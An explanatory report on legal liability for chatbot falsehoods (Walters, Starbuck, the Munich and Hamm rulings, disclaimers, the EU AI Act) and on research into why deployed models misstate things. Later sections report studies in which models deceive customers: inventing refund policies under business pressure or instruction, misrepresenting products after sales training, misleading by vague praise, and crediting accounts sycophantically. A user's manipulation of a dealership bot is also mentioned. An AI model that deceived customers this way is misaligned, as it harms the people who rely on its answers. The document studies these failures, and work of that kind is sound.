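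A company might instead argue that the chatbot is the other provider. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, raises this possibility and quotes Volokh's objection that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". The Munich judges had a similar worry. Section 230 also requires a provider to be a "person or entity", and a chatbot is probably neither.

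Courts have also treated compiled information as a company's own. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was at least partly responsible for creating the dossiers on individuals in its marketplace. Goldman criticizes the court's reasoning that a company loses immunity by "shaping" content, but that reasoning would help someone suing over an AI summary, which shapes its sources far more than a list of links does.

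No US court seems to have directly decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's false statement about someone. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), many of the early disputes over conversational AI don't depend on Section 230. The Hoover Institution's description of *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a July interview with Volokh, states without qualification that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. That is probably right when a chatbot invents a claim but less certain when it summarizes existing material.

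Suppose an anonymous review falsely accuses the pump manufacturer of selling used pumps as new, and someone asks an AI search tool about the company. The table is an extrapolation from the German judgments and the wording of Section 230.

| What the AI answer contains | German law | Section 230 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The review, word for word and marked as a quotation | Probably only indirect responsibility | Probably protected |
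| An accurate paraphrase of the review | Direct responsibility on Munich's reasoning, but not on Berlin's | Unclear |
| A true complaint about a different company, attached to the manufacturer | Direct responsibility on Munich's reasoning | Probably not protected |
| An accusation that appears nowhere else | Direct responsibility on Munich's reasoning | Very probably not protected |

### Walters v. OpenAI

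Even without Section 230, an American claimant has to prove fault. *Walters v. OpenAI* shows how difficult this can be.

Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host who supports gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia in 2023. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a journalist writing about an unrelated lawsuit had asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint, and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. The court refused to dismiss Walters's case in January 2024, in an *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* that gave no detailed reasons. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes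 the suit as apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content.

Besides the warnings, the journalist's admission that he had not believed the summary hurt Walters's case, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn report that the judge also accepted their arguments that Walters could not recover damages and had not shown that OpenAI was at fault in any way.

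Under American law, a private person generally has to prove that the defendant was at least negligent. A public figure has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts call this "actual malice", though it doesn't require spite.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, points out that when the defendant is a company, the relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's. The claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. An investor misled by a chatbot faces the same difficulty in proving scienter. In *Walters*, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT sometimes hallucinates was not enough.

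None of these findings settles whether the summary was OpenAI's statement.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a stronger argument about fault because he complained repeatedly. In December 2023 he discovered that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. On July 31 and August 12, 2025, Starbuck sent two further notices, which Google's legal department received.

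His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI generated between August 14 and October 17, 2025, after those notices. They include false claims that he had sexually assaulted several women, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of them is true.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). She relied heavily on Delaware's low standard for this stage, under which a claim survives if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. Adams distinguished *Walters* because the judge in that case had ruled after seeing the evidence, and because Walters had no comparable history of complaints. She added that Delaware law doesn't require proof that any reader believed the statement.

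Some of Starbuck's allegations come from the chatbot's own output. He alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system that he said constantly made things up. Adams thought it too early to rule out that the AI could examine its own programming and report on it accurately. She was applying a generous standard, but these admissions are very weak evidence. A language model can make up a precise number of users as easily as a criminal record, and a person who asks leading questions may get the confession they hoped for.

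The notices are much better evidence. If they identified the accusations, and the people responsible for the AI's output read them and did nothing, Starbuck may be able to prove actual malice. But Adams had not seen the notices and did not know what they contained. She also left open whether a legal department is among those responsible for a chatbot's statements. Google will presumably argue that its lawyers don't control the model, and it may be right. But if a court accepts that argument, a company could protect itself by sending complaints to people who can't correct the model's output.

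The decision does not settle attribution either. Google assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on the wider issue. Her opinion doesn't mention Section 230. Google can still cite its warnings in its defense and challenge the evidence. *Walters* also survived a motion to dismiss but later failed.

### The other American suits

Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had sued Meta because its chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. He later dropped that case. As of early December 2026, no American court seems to have held an AI company liable for defamation over its model's output.

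Wolf River's suit may be a better test than Starbuck's. If the court treats Wolf River as a private business rather than a public figure, the company may have to prove only negligence. Cancelled contracts are also much easier to document than an audience size estimated by the chatbot itself.

Other claims involve subtler errors than an invented crime. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, the AI allegedly merged documents about two people with similar names, much as Google's Overview confused the Munich publishers with other companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and X as the eighth and ninth American claims of this kind. The SEC had accused Grybniak of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A federal court found that he had sold them without registration, but it never ruled that he had committed fraud, and he settled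 without admitting the SEC's allegations. Grybniak alleges that Google's AI and X's Grok told users that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or deception, and that they kept doing so after he complained.

Newspapers often face claims like this, that a report exaggerated the contents of a document. Section 230 will also be hardest to apply to these claims. Most of what the AI tools wrote about Grybniak came from public records, and the SEC did accuse him of fraud. But if he is right, the records contained no court ruling against him, and the AI tools added one.

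## Warnings, disclaimers and the duty to check

Air Canada, Aesthetify, Google and OpenAI all argued that people should not simply have believed what their AI systems wrote. Only OpenAI, which had repeatedly warned its users, won on this point. The provider in Hangzhou also benefited from its warnings. Even a well-placed notice is not always enough, because a notice that helps with one legal question can be useless for another.

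Suppose the pump manufacturer adds a line of text under its chatbot. It has three main options:

- "You are chatting with an AI assistant."
- "Answers may contain errors."
- "Answers are not statements by the company."

A customer who knows she is dealing with a machine may have less reason to rely on what it writes, or to think it can grant her a discount. But her knowing this has little to do with whether the answer is the organization's. Bank customers know that a cash machine is a machine, and they still take the balance on its screen to come from the bank.

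The warning about errors also bears on reliance, and more directly. It bears on fault too, because it may help the manufacturer show that it took care. It doesn't help with attribution, just as a railway that prints "times may change" on its timetable has still published the timetable.

A disclaimer concerns attribution only if it denies that the chatbot speaks for the company, and that denial is weak when the chatbot uses the company's name. A court is unlikely to let the company invite customers to bring their questions to the chatbot and then withdraw the invitation in small print. The SEC was similarly skeptical of disclaimers on links. A denial may work better for a general-purpose assistant. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, commented in 浙江法治报 that the Hangzhou court had considered an express statement in the user agreement when it decided that the assistant could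 not make promises for its provider.

### Who had to check

Air Canada pointed out that its chatbot's answer linked to the correct refund rule. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot because there was "no reason why Mr. Moffatt should know" that one section of the website was accurate and another wasn't. A customer can also make a sensible inquiry and still not discover the error. Moffatt telephoned the airline that day, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned refunds after travel.

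Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and believe every answer needs checking. It added that they would also look at the directors' profiles on its website, which were accurate. In the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the Hamm judges replied that there is no general rule that consumers think this way. They thought many people particularly trust a computer's answer because they see machines as less prone to error than humans. They added that if customers distrusted chatbots, Aesthetify would surely not have installed one.

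The judges cited no research for this view of consumers, and their last point is weaker than it seems, because a business may install a chatbot to save on staff even if its customers only half trust it. The point is stronger against Aesthetify, whose chatbot offered an appointment after each false answer. The company could hardly argue that nobody would take those answers seriously when it was inviting patients to book on the basis of them.

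Google made much the same argument in Munich. The judges were willing to assume that users could check an AI Overview against its links and knew they should, but thought this made no difference, because a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. They compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. The LG München I judgment describes the Overview as complete in itself, with no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges also observed that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

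In *Walters*, the warnings were harder to miss. OpenAI's brief, available from Law360, states that a notice directly below the text box warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Covington reports that ChatGPT also told Riehl, the journalist, that it could not open the link to the lawsuit he wanted summarized and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed. Riehl already knew that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that within 90 minutes he knew it had done so again. Judge Cason concluded that a reasonable user like him would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it. She also counted OpenAI's efforts to warn users as evidence against actual malice.

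The Hangzhou court treated warnings as part of the provider's duty of care. A provider must conspicuously explain that its output may be inaccurate. When major interests are at stake, it must also give a direct warning at that moment. According to CTILS, this last duty covers professional questions that involve personal or property safety. The provider in this case had met these requirements with notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently in the chat interface.

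| Case | Notice | What the reader knew | Did the notice or the chance to check help the company? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Moffatt* | None mentioned, but the answer linked to the correct page | Nothing that suggested an error | No |
| Hamm | None mentioned, but accurate profiles were on the website | The court considered the average consumer | No |
| Munich | An "AI Overview" label and links, with no warning in the text | The court considered users in general | No |
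| *Walters* | Repeated warnings, some about the document in question | ChatGPT sometimes invented things | Yes, on the meaning of the output and on fault |
| Hangzhou | Notices on the welcome page, in the agreement and in the chat | He disputed the answer during the chat | Yes, on fault |

### Why the results differ

Who reads the statement matters a great deal. *Walters* concerned one experienced and suspicious journalist, while the Munich judges had to consider anyone who might search for the publishers. Google's Overview could mislead thousands of people even if a few well-informed users did not believe it. The German claimants also wanted to stop the statements, not to recover money for a particular person's reliance, so what one reader knew mattered less.

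It also matters whether the reader had a better source to check. Riehl was asking about a court document that he could read himself, and Liang found the correct information on the university's website. Moffatt, however, was asking Air Canada about its own rules. Customers who want to check a company's answer usually have to go back to the same company, so it seems odd to blame them for believing the first answer.

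Checking does little to protect outsiders. The Munich publishers could not make strangers compare the Overview with its sources, and a reader who did would have found only that no linked page mentioned the supposed connection. A warning may lead some readers to doubt an accusation, but it does not protect the accused from readers who still believe it.

Goldman observes that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. That would be a very broad reading of *Walters*, because Cason also relied on what Riehl knew. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that Cason did not create a general test of the "reasonable AI user", though her approach may influence English courts. If ChatGPT had given the same summary to a reader who had never used it, *Walters* would help OpenAI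 less.

Warnings can also count against the people who receive them. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations invented by AI, treating these as professional failures to verify rather than excusable errors by a tool. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a public database that listed 1,434 cases involving AI hallucinations by mid-May 2026. A lawyer can't use the warning under the text box as a defense, since she was warned to check. A deployer is in a similar position if the developer has warned it that the model invents facts.

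### Do warnings change what people do?

A court that gives weight to a warning usually assumes that people will act on it. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies relevant to that assumption and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Someone may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error.

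In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Some saw the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and others saw no warning. The notice did not change how closely the students followed ChatGPT's advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images, with advice from a language model that was sometimes wrong. Other participants saw highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, or advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment. But participants generally got no better at relying on the advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, and some became more confident after a bad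 decision. This is a problem for deployers, because a warning that also makes customers doubt correct answers makes the chatbot less useful without protecting them much.

In another 2025 experiment, Spearing and colleagues warned people in advance that AI was an unreliable source. The warning lowered their general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. A customer may therefore agree that chatbots make mistakes and still believe a false answer from one.

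Where a notice appears may matter less than lawyers hope, though the evidence is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages about finance, health or AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. On a five-point scale, participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.23 when it was small, 3.40 when it was bold and 3.26 when it was a banner, and the differences were not statistically significant. The ratings are hard to interpret because even people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12. Some participants took the warning as a sign of honesty. One wrote that it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it.

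More specific help seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, while explanations alone made them rely more on right and wrong answers alike. In a 2023 study, Cabrera, Perer and Hong told users where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them detect errors in three kinds of task.

None of these experiments involved a customer asking a shop about refunds, and Blanchard and colleagues found little research on chatbots that speak for an organization. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 users in the German-speaking world, participants often checked answers that mattered to them personally or professionally, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions. This supports the Hamm judges' doubt that consumers check everything, but it gives them less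 support in their own case, because choosing a cosmetic surgeon isn't an everyday matter.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people are told they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply if this is obvious, in the circumstances, to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The information must be clear and must be given no later than the first interaction. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which this duty applies.

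A "provider" under the Act can be the company that trained the model or a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A clinic that commissions a chatbot from an IT firm may therefore be the chatbot's provider. A shop that only subscribes to a vendor's finished product probably isn't a provider, but it should still make sure the vendor's disclosure is visible on its website.

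Article 50 also covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The deployer that publishes it must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception only removes the duty to disclose, so somebody may still be answerable for text that carries the label.

Blanchard and colleagues connect Article 50 of the AI Act with measures that shape how users respond to AI but don't make its answers more accurate. A clinic could comply fully and its chatbot could still invent a medical title. Article 50 doesn't settle whether the clinic is answerable for that title, and the Munich judges saw no conflict between the Act and ordinary German law. They noted that, to the extent the Act already applied in May 2026, it only gave people a right to complain to a regulator, in addition to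 their existing legal remedies. The judges attributed Google's summaries to Google even though it had labeled them AI Overviews.

A company can weaken its position by failing to disclose that a customer is dealing with a bot. A customer who thinks that a bot like BMW Toronto's Quinn is a human salesman has more reason to believe that it can agree to a price, which strengthens his case on reliance and apparent authority.

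### A notice buried in the terms

Suppose the pump manufacturer's only warning is clause 14 of its website terms, which requires customers to verify everything the chatbot tells them. A customer clicks "accept" without reading the terms, as most people do. The manufacturer can prove that she agreed to the clause, but not that she had any reason to doubt the chatbot's answer.

The clause would probably not satisfy the Hangzhou court, which required conspicuous notices and had more to consider than the user agreement. Google offered further explanations behind a three-dot menu, but the Munich judges found no hint of unreliability in the Overview itself. OpenAI's terms made users take "ultimate responsibility" for checking, but the passages of Cason's order that Goldman quotes rely on warnings Riehl had received and on his own experience. A warning on a login page is not much better than one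 in the terms. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes a university chatbot that displayed its warning about hallucinations only on the login page, and argues that the university's logo leads users to regard the system as approved.

The result might be different if clause 14 excluded liability instead of giving a warning. A court would then have to decide whether the exclusion was part of the contract and whether consumer law allowed it. Rivers left this open in *Moffatt*. Even a valid exclusion would not normally bind outsiders such as the Munich publishers, who had not agreed to it.

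### A notice beside a confident price

A visible notice causes a different problem. The chatbot replies, "The X200 costs $3,900, including delivery," and a line underneath reads, "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." The real price is $4,400.

If the checkout displays the correct price of $4,400 before the customer pays, she will struggle to show that she relied on the wrong one, with or without the notice. If the manufacturer gives quotes only through its chatbot, she can't follow the notice's instruction to check the price because she has no other source. Between these extremes is the case where she could check the price by telephoning the sales department.

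Whether a court should expect a customer to check the answers of a manufacturer's chatbot depends partly on how long checking takes. If 3% of the answers are false, she would have to check about 33 to find one error. At three minutes each, that would take about 100 minutes. The manufacturer could automatically compare every quoted price with its own price list. It therefore seems more sensible to make the manufacturer responsible for checking, at least for facts it controls.

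When the stakes are higher, users have more reason to check an answer, but organizations also have more reason to warn them properly. If an engineer asks a manufacturer's chatbot for a pump's pressure limit and a mistake could wreck a factory, a court might well expect her to spend three minutes checking the data sheet. A notice from the manufacturer such as "Confirm the pressure limit in this data sheet before installation", with a link, would fit the Hangzhou court's approach. It is also closer to the kind of help that worked in experiments, because it identifies what to check and makes checking easy. A general notice repeated under every answer gives her no specific reason to doubt this one.

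### A user who leads the chatbot

Customers often ask leading questions in good faith. Someone who asks, "I can return this within 90 days, right?" may have misremembered the policy. Deployers should expect such questions, and a chatbot that agrees with every mistaken customer is not a very useful source of information. In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam", and the judges were concerned with Google's answer, not the search term.

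The user who deliberately manipulated the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into a one-dollar sale could not have reasonably relied on its answer, so a court could reject the claim without deciding whose statement it was. *Walters* is less clear-cut. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl asked for the summary repeatedly, and Cason cited expert evidence that Riehl's prompting techniques and his choice to ignore the warnings had contributed to the false output.

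The hardest cases involve people who rely on a chatbot's answer to someone else's prompts. Suppose a user spends forty minutes prompting a manufacturer's chatbot until it states that its X200 pump can handle seawater, then posts a screenshot of the final answer. A farmer sees the screenshot and buys the pump. The farmer did not manipulate the chatbot, and the answer carries the manufacturer's name. But he is relying on the user's post, and the user hid how he obtained the answer. The farmer therefore has a better claim against the user than against the manufacturer, though he may not be able to find the user.

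The manufacturer's defense would be much weaker if an ordinary question produced the same answer. The Hamm judges did not have to rule on provoked statements, because they considered the questions in that case neutral. Other courts could ask whether the chatbot gives the false answer to a neutral question. Its answers may vary, so one correct reply wouldn't prove that the user manipulated it. The full conversation would be better evidence. A screenshot can leave out earlier prompts, while the company can keep a complete log, so it seems fair to expect the company to prove manipulation.

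## Why deployed models misstate things and what reduces it

A deployer that wants its chatbot to give fewer false answers has to decide what it expects of the model and find out why the model gets things wrong. Putting a warning under the chatbot doesn't make its answers more accurate.

A sensible aim is honest representation, meaning that the model tells people what the organization has good reason to believe, and says so when it doesn't know. A chatbot can represent the pump manufacturer honestly and still be wrong, for example if it gives customers a pressure limit that the company's laboratory measured with a faulty gauge nobody had reason to doubt.

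Honest representation also differs from following company policy. If managers cut the return period from 90 days to 30 but leave the old period on the help page, a chatbot that repeats this approved text misinforms customers. A policy can itself be misleading, for example if it forbids the chatbot to mention a known defect.

Even an honest model, in the sense of one that states only what it believes, can misstate things. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes a spokesperson who tells the public something that she believes but other staff know to be false. We might say that the company has lied, even though she hasn't. The chatbot is in the same position if the manufacturer's engineers know that a pump corrodes in seawater but nobody has put this in the chatbot's documents.

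### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognized as such. Whether a statement is negligent depends on what information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject, and how strict the field's standards are. It doesn't depend on why the system made the statement, so nobody has to establish what the system believed or intended. Evans and colleagues prefer this standard to a rule that models may state only what they believe, partly because that rule would reward developers for building models that believe convenient falsehoods.

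The proposal also divides responsibility in a way that fits deployed chatbots. The developer is responsible for a falsehood if it built a system that doesn't reliably aim at truth. The "principal", roughly the deployer, is responsible if its instructions caused the falsehood. Nobody is to blame if the system reasonably relied on an outside source that turned out to be wrong, but a deployer that supplies misleading documents can't use this defense.

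The standard deliberately leaves out true statements that mislead. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes a customer who asks a support agent about a laptop's touchscreen and weight. The laptop doesn't suit her, but the agent replies with vague praise, saying for example that the screen "feels intuitive and modern". The agent scores zero for deception if only false claims are counted, but a high 0.6 if the score is based on how mistaken the customer's beliefs are. Honest representation has to cover this case, because the company knows the laptop's weight.

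A general duty of truthfulness faces several objections. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that philosophers disagree about what truth is, and that biased judges of truth could train models to flatter them. Participants in the policy roundtable described in *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024) generally preferred rules for particular sectors and risks, and free-speech law could block broader ones. Evans and colleagues themselves worry that political interests could capture whoever decides what is true, that mistaken beliefs could become fixed, and that models might add caveats to everything.

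These are serious objections to regulating what a general assistant may write about politics or history. They are much weaker as objections to regulating a shop's statements about its own refund period, because the shop sets the period and can look it up.

### Why models guess

Some misstatements are plain errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces many of them to how developers train and score models.

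A model first learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that generating only valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones, and that a model's error rate at this stage is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially difficult. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% wrong. A small company's warranty terms are arbitrary in the same way, and may not appear in the training text.

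Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for that answer. If a model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.6 if it guesses and zero if it answers "I don't know".

Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores zero. For the model that is 60% sure, guessing now scores an average of 0.6 − (0.4 × 9) = −3 points, so it should decline to answer. In general, answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above the target.

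This argument is theoretical, and its mathematical bound applies to models before the later training. Still, a deployer can easily create the same incentive. If a company judges its support bot by the share of conversations it closes without staff, a confident guess scores better than "I don't know."

### Missing documents and agreeable answers

Giving the model company documents helps, but it still has to find the right ones and apply them correctly. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented bank that had 698 documents on its products and procedures. Models had to complete 97 customer requests, each needing about 19 documents on average. The best success rate was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. When the researchers gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best rate was still only 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5.

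These models are from late 2025, and a failed task isn't necessarily a false statement, but similar failures also occur in customer service. In about 23% of the failures, models searched inefficiently or made unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many models assumed she meant credit cards. About 14.5% of the failures involved products whose terms affect each other. Shi and colleagues also built their documents to be consistent, while many companies' documents are not. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, contradicted a page on the airline's website.

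Models also tend to accept what the user tells them. This tendency accounted for about 4% of the failures at the invented bank. In one task, a customer asked for the money from a disputed charge, claiming that the bank had approved all her disputes. The bank's system showed that the charge was still under review, but many models credited her account without checking. A bot that answers "yes" to a customer who has misremembered the refund period makes a similar mistake.

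### Pressure to sell or to refuse

Some false answers serve the deployer's interests. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied whether training models to win customers makes them less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning pitches. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 new products.

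| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, trained on winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, trained on comments too | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, trained on winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, trained on comments too | 50.5% | 1.27% |

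The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. But these figures come from different versions of the training, and the 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in every 1,024. Qwen became less accurate while gaining almost no sales.

The results are still worrying because misrepresentation rose in all four sales comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. The sales gains also carried over to real people, who in 520 of 925 comparisons preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained on comments. A seller that trained its bot this way would see sales improve and might never notice the extra false claims.

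KnownLieBench, a newer benchmark from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), is closer to ordinary customer service. It covers eight areas, including retail and airline refunds, security deposits and insurance claims. Each model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the benchmark scores only cases where it answers correctly, so a later false denial can't be due to ignorance. The model then talks to a simulated customer, with either a private business reason to deny the claim or an explicit instruction to deny it and give a false explanation.

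With only the business reason, the 18 models lied in about a quarter of cases on average. GPT-5.5 never lied, Claude Opus 4.8 lied in at most one of 64 cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 36–39%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 52–54%. With the explicit instruction, the average rose to about 69%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from under 2% to around 37%, but GPT-5.5 still never lied. Outside debt collection, most of the lies involved an invented policy, such as a rule against refunding opened packages.

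The same researchers found that training some open models to favor the company did not significantly increase how often they lied, while training for honesty reduced it. This doesn't contradict El and Zou, who found small increases. Together, the results suggest that a deployer faces a greater risk from choosing a model that already misleads customers under slight pressure than from sales training.

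### How well models follow company policy

The most widely used tests of customer-service agents are the τ-bench family, in which a model talks to a simulated customer, looks up records, and changes orders or bookings according to a written policy. On the airline part of the second version, τ²-bench, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* ranked GPT-5.1 first with 80.0% on November 20, 2026, when that model was about a year old. *tau2 bench airline*, apparently a copy of OpenRouter's table from another date, lists Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon at about 79%. On the telecom part, where the model must also guide the customer through repairs, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%.

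These scores no longer reveal much about which model is better. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, uses the airline test to compare the companies hosting the models rather than the models themselves. Errors in the test may cause some of the remaining failures. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page reports known problems, such as incorrect answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, notes that invalid tasks remain after revisions.

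A high score is also weak evidence of honest representation. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the original τ-bench checks whether the final records are correct and whether the replies contain the required information, so a model could pass even if it also invented a policy. The paper mainly argues that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in areas such as banking, insurance and health care, and scored the conversation as well as the result. It drew its requirements from US regulations. For example, a bank that wants written confirmation of a disputed payment must tell the customer and give her the address to send it to. Models reached the right result in 69% of runs but also met every requirement along the way in only 14% of runs, so about four out of five apparent successes missed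 at least one requirement. One minor lapse was enough to fail a run, and a lapse isn't necessarily a breach of the law.

Newer benchmarks are beginning to cover this gap, but not always in the main score. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), whose banking task comes from τ²-bench, also measures whether answers are based on the documents and whether the model verified what it should have, but only "for information purposes".

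### Limiting answers to approved text

The simplest measure is to let the chatbot answer only from documents that the company has approved. Shi and colleagues tested models on tasks at a fictional bank. Without any documents, the models completed about 2% of tasks on average. This rose to between 17% and 19%, depending on the search method, when they could search the documents, and to 32% when they were given exactly the right ones. Models given all 698 documents at once scored about 12% at best. A deployer probably gains more from a short, current and well-organized set of documents than from uploading everything it has.

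A chatbot can make false statements even when it draws only on approved documents. Aesthetify's chatbot invented medical titles although, according to the company, it used only the company's own texts. Kalai and colleagues note that searching documents reduces hallucination, but that a model trained to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing useful. For facts such as prices and deadlines, the application could display an approved sentence word for word and use the model only to choose which one. The model could still choose the wrong sentence, but it couldn't invent a new policy.

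### Checking answers and handing over to staff

A deployer can also check each answer before the customer sees it. The best evidence comes from a related task in *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026), where models judged whether sales deals followed company rules. In 31 of 35 deals that broke the rules, a claim in the sales conversation contradicted the company's records. Models relying on their own reasoning caught 2 of those 31 deals, while a procedure that checked the claims against the records caught 28.

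That very large improvement came from changing the model's task rather than using a bigger model. The same approach should work for a chatbot's statements about prices, stock and refund periods, which a program can compare with a database. It would work less well for judging whether a pump suits a particular factory, because no record contains the answer. Deployers also need to measure how often the check blocks correct answers, since a check that blocks nearly everything will also catch most errors.

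Checking every reply thoroughly can be slow. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) observes that a simple process using few resources is enough for many requests. It reserves extra control for the difficult ones, which involve several connected goals or change the customer's records. *PolicyGuide* (2026) guides the model through the whole procedure instead of only guarding a single action, which suits rules about the order of steps. Aesthetify's fix, a new instruction plus a filter for one word, was a much cruder version of the same idea.

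If a check fails or the documents contain no answer, the chatbot can hand the customer to a person. The confidence target from Kalai and colleagues offers a threshold for doing so. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct automated answer does good, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. This requires a reliable estimate of that likelihood, which the model's stated confidence may not provide.

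There is little evidence on how well current models judge when to hand a conversation to staff. *SupportAgentBench* (2026), from the support software company Adelante, tests this with 120 routine conversations and 24 that the model must hand over. It ranks models mainly by how often they hand over requests they could have solved. Unnecessary handovers cost a business money, but the results on the 24 conversations that require a handover matter more to a deployer worried about false statements.

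### Testing before launch and sampling afterwards

A deployer can adapt the design of KnownLieBench to its own chatbot. It would first ask the model neutral questions with the relevant policy included in the prompt, then ask the same questions through the finished chatbot, with the real system prompt. If the model answers the neutral questions wrongly, it can't apply the policy, and the deployer should rewrite the policy or choose another model. If only the finished chatbot answers wrongly, the cause may be the search that retrieves the policy, or an instruction such as "keep refunds to a minimum". The deployer can find out which by removing that instruction and asking again.

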